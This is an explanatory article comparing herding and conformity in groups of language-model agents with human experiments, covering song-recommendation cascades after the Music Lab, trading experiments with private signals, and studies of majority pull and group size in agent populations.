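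Another test is to describe the fruit vote and ask the model how a person called agent_00 would vote. If its predictions change with the open ballot and the performance review just as its own votes do, there is little reason to think its votes involve more than such a prediction. That could still be good enough for a researcher who wants to simulate people, if the changes are as large as they are in people. The weak response to an ally suggests that they are often smaller.

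## What happens when each answer is shown to those who answer next?

An early lead can grow until it decides the outcome. In an October 2026 experiment with song recommendations, this effect was stronger in groups of language models than it had been among people in a similar experiment twenty years earlier. In a trading experiment, however, models followed the crowd less than financial professionals did.

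### How a small difference becomes a large one

Most experiments with models use a fixed set of peer opinions, so the model's own answer affects nobody else. In a feedback loop, each answer becomes part of what later participants see.

Suppose a researcher repeatedly picks a random member of a large group, shows them how many of the others currently prefer song A to song B, and asks which they prefer. Say 60 per cent prefer A. If members who see this choose A 59 per cent of the time, A's lead shrinks, the next members see a smaller lead, and the group drifts to an even split. If they choose A 62 per cent of the time, the lead grows, and under one simple rule of behaviour the group settles at about 83 per cent for A.

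The individuals in the two cases differ by three percentage points, but the groups differ by 33. A model that is only slightly more conformist than people could therefore produce very different groups. With fixed peers, a researcher would need thousands of trials to detect the individual difference reliably. The loop can also make a song's lead permanent, even if the song got ahead by chance.

### The Music Lab

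The best-known experiment with such a loop is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website for teenagers.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of several "worlds". In the independent world, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the eight influence worlds, they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and people could not see the counts from other worlds. The eight worlds were therefore separate repeats of the same experiment, with the same songs and the same kind of people.

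Salganik and colleagues did this twice. In the version with weak influence, the website showed the songs in random order with their download counts. In the version with strong influence, it listed them from most to least downloaded.

In both versions, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in every influence world than in the independent world. A song's success also varied considerably from one influence world to another. Both effects were larger under strong influence. The songs that people liked best independently never did very badly and the least liked never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

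*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, secretly inverted the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though some of the best songs eventually regained their popularity.

### The same design with 13 models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They used an AI music program to create 48 new songs, so that nothing about them could have been in the models' training data, and gave the models only the titles and lyrics.

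Each simulated participant, or agent, had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. It read the 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In the influence worlds, it also saw how many recommendations each song had received, and its own recommendations raised the counts for the next agent.

For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one independent world with 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds with 720 agents each. Eight of the influence worlds showed the titles in random order, and the other eight sorted them by popularity. All the agents in a world ran on the same model.

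This design partly addresses Zhou and colleagues' objection that experiments with invented peers involve no interaction. The counts came from earlier agents' real choices, although the agents couldn't talk to each other.

### Divergence and unpredictability

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Divergence is how far the choices in an influence world depart from those in the independent world:

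divergence = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in the influence world and *q*ᵢ is its share in the independent world. The result is zero if all the shares match. (Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count to avoid dividing by zero.)

Unpredictability is how much a song's share differs between two influence worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of worlds. Take three songs and two influence worlds:

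| Song | Independent world | Influence world 1 | Influence world 2 | Difference between worlds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| B | 30% | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

For world 1, the divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.376 − 0.110 − 0.069 = 0.20

The same calculation gives 0.34 for world 2, so the average is 0.27. Unpredictability is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.40.

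If world 2 had turned out exactly like world 1, the average divergence would be 0.20 but unpredictability would be zero. Seeing the counts would have made the favourite even more popular, by the same amount in each world. High unpredictability means the winner depends on who happened to choose first.

### What the models did

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human value under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

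Reasoning models did better on both measures. The eight non-reasoning models diverged 3.2 times as far as the five reasoning models under strong influence, and were more than twice as unpredictable as people. The reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

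The published unpredictability values are easier to understand when converted to the share of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to make one world match another. With 48 songs, this share is 24 times the unpredictability. For the non-reasoning models, it was about 7 per cent when agents chose independently. Under strong influence it was 70 per cent, so two groups of the same model, given the same songs and instructions, recommended mostly different music.

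More capable models also tended to diverge less. The correlation between divergence and a model's score on a general intelligence index was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. With 13 models, the weaker correlation could be due to chance. Most of the reasoning models also have high scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

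Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's final success: its popularity in the independent world and the choices of the first 30 participants in its own world. The table gives the correlations.

| Participants | Weak influence: independent popularity | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent popularity | Strong influence: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
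| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | > 0.99 |

In the Gemma 3 4B worlds with strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices almost entirely determined the ranking for the other 690. The high correlation between the two groups suggests influence here because the early choices had so little to do with what the model recommended independently. Otherwise, the agents might have agreed simply because they had the same tastes.

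People's choices also moved closer to the independent ranking over time. The researchers split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and correlated each half with that ranking. The later half had the higher correlation in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A longer experiment might still have shown the models' choices moving closer to the ranking.

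### How fair is the comparison with people?

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a rough benchmark because people and models did different tasks. People heard songs, chose how many to sample and decided whether to download them, while models read lyrics, always picked four songs and decided whether to recommend them. Under weak influence, people also saw the songs in a grid, while models saw them in a list. The researchers conclude that only a new human experiment with the models' exact task could rule out these differences as the cause of the gap between human and model results.

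The lack of sound may matter most. Someone who hears a song knows at once whether they like it, but a model has only a title and some lyrics to judge by. People might also rely more on the counts if they had to choose songs from titles and lyrics. Allowing agents to read 12 songs instead of four lowered the models' average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, so the limit of four songs explains part of the effect.

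The ninefold difference probably also exaggerates the contrast. Even in the independent world, the models' recommendations were much more unequal than people's downloads, and some songs got very few. Divergence depends on ratios, so it rises steeply when such a song becomes popular. A song that reaches a 20 per cent share adds 0.46 to the sum if its independent share was 2 per cent, and 0.92 if it was 0.2 per cent. Unpredictability uses differences instead of ratios, and by that measure the gap between models and people was much smaller.

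The strong-influence comparison may understate how much more the models responded to popularity than people did. Even when the order was random, people tended to pick songs near the top of the list, while most models hardly did. Sorting by popularity therefore helped the leading songs among people for a reason unrelated to the counts.

### Traders who ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found less herding in models than in people. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 financial professionals in London traded an imaginary asset. In place of the professionals, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

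The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, white or blue, that points to the right value 70 per cent of the time. Traders also see the price and all earlier trades. They state in advance whether they would buy, sell or do nothing after each signal. A computer then picks one trader, carries out that trader's decision and adjusts the price. This repeats for a total of eight periods.

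A trader is herding if, when most earlier traders have bought, they would buy whichever signal they received. In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so following one's own signal is always profitable. In the other, the program that sets the price treats most trades as uninformative, so the price moves too little and following the crowd can be profitable.

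Hansen and Lee (2026) later published a more detailed breakdown of the human decisions:

| Decision | People, full price adjustment | Models, full price adjustment | People, slow price adjustment | Models, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal, whichever it is | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Trade with the crowd after either signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trade against the crowd after either signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

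Most of the remaining decisions involved not trading after one or both signals. The models clearly herded less than people did, but people herded in only about one decision in twenty, so the two groups differed much less in how often they herded than in how often they followed their own signals.

The models' independence was sometimes a mistake. In one session with slow price adjustment, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a white signal (70 per cent of 100) and at 30 after a blue one, so it would buy after white and sell after blue. But the earlier purchases were evidence that other traders had seen white signals. Given that evidence, the asset was worth 96 after a white signal and 83 after a blue one, so buying was right either way. Herding would have been profitable in 37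 per cent of the models' decisions in this version, but they never did it.

### Why songs and shares gave different results

The private signal is the most likely explanation. The prompt gave the models a number for how reliable their own information was, which they could turn into a price with one multiplication. A model choosing songs had no such number for its own judgment, only a count of what others had recommended.

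The models followed their own signals more than 99 per cent of the time even in a version that Hansen and Lee ran with a fixed price, so price changes can't be the main reason for the difference. They could still explain part of it, because when many traders buy, the asset becomes more expensive and the next purchase less attractive, whereas a popular song costs no more than an unpopular one.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) describes another trading experiment, in which 20 copies of a model traded an asset whose value they could calculate. Prices were much closer to that value than in 19 human markets. Some models, such as Grok-2, still produced a price bubble, though a much smaller one than people typically did.

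A prompt that pointed out when herding was profitable was enough to overcome the trading models' resistance, and they herded in 47 per cent of decisions with slow price adjustment. Changing the signal colours so that red was good and green was bad led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to buy on bad news and sell on good in every decision. Hansen and Lee tested none of the 13 models in the song experiment, so differences between models may also have contributed to the different results.

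### Majorities, biases and group size

Two further studies from 2026 explain how groups of models settle on an answer, but neither includes a comparison with people.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, treat each agent as subject to two forces, the pull of the majority and the model's own bias. They repeatedly showed one of 50 agents the opinions of the other 49 and asked which of two opinions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, this formula fitted most of the answers well:

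probability of choosing A = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of the majority's pull, and *h* is the model's bias towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The 59 and 62 per cent in the example come from this formula with *h* = 0 and β at 0.9 and 1.2 respectively. The tipping point is β = 1, above which a majority can sustain itself.

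A strong enough pull can hold a group to an opinion that its members would otherwise reject. If β is 2, a group can stay with B even when its agents would choose A up to about 74 per cent of the time with the others evenly split. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents, for instance, moved towards "gender self-identification" from an even split, but nearly always stayed with "biological sex classification" if 90 per cent of the agents started there. They always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, whatever the starting point.

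De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, which seems to contradict the song experiment. The difference between the tasks may explain this. The prompt in De Marzo's study contained little except the other agents' opinions, so a model that was good at using the information in its prompt would rely mostly on those opinions.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Groups sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference where the model had none.

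The outcome was more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time, groups of ten 72 per cent, groups of 100 98 per cent, and groups of 1,000 practically always. A few chance matches early on could decide the outcome in a small group, but they averaged out in a large one.

Large groups were far less predictable in the song experiment, where worlds of 720 agents often ended up with different favourites. This may be because everyone sees the song counts and the counts never expire, so the first few choices influence all the later ones. In the word game, an early choice affects only one partner, who forgets it after five more encounters. The game also rewards agents for matching, which makes following a partner a good strategy, so the results are weak evidence of how readily models conform without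 a reward.
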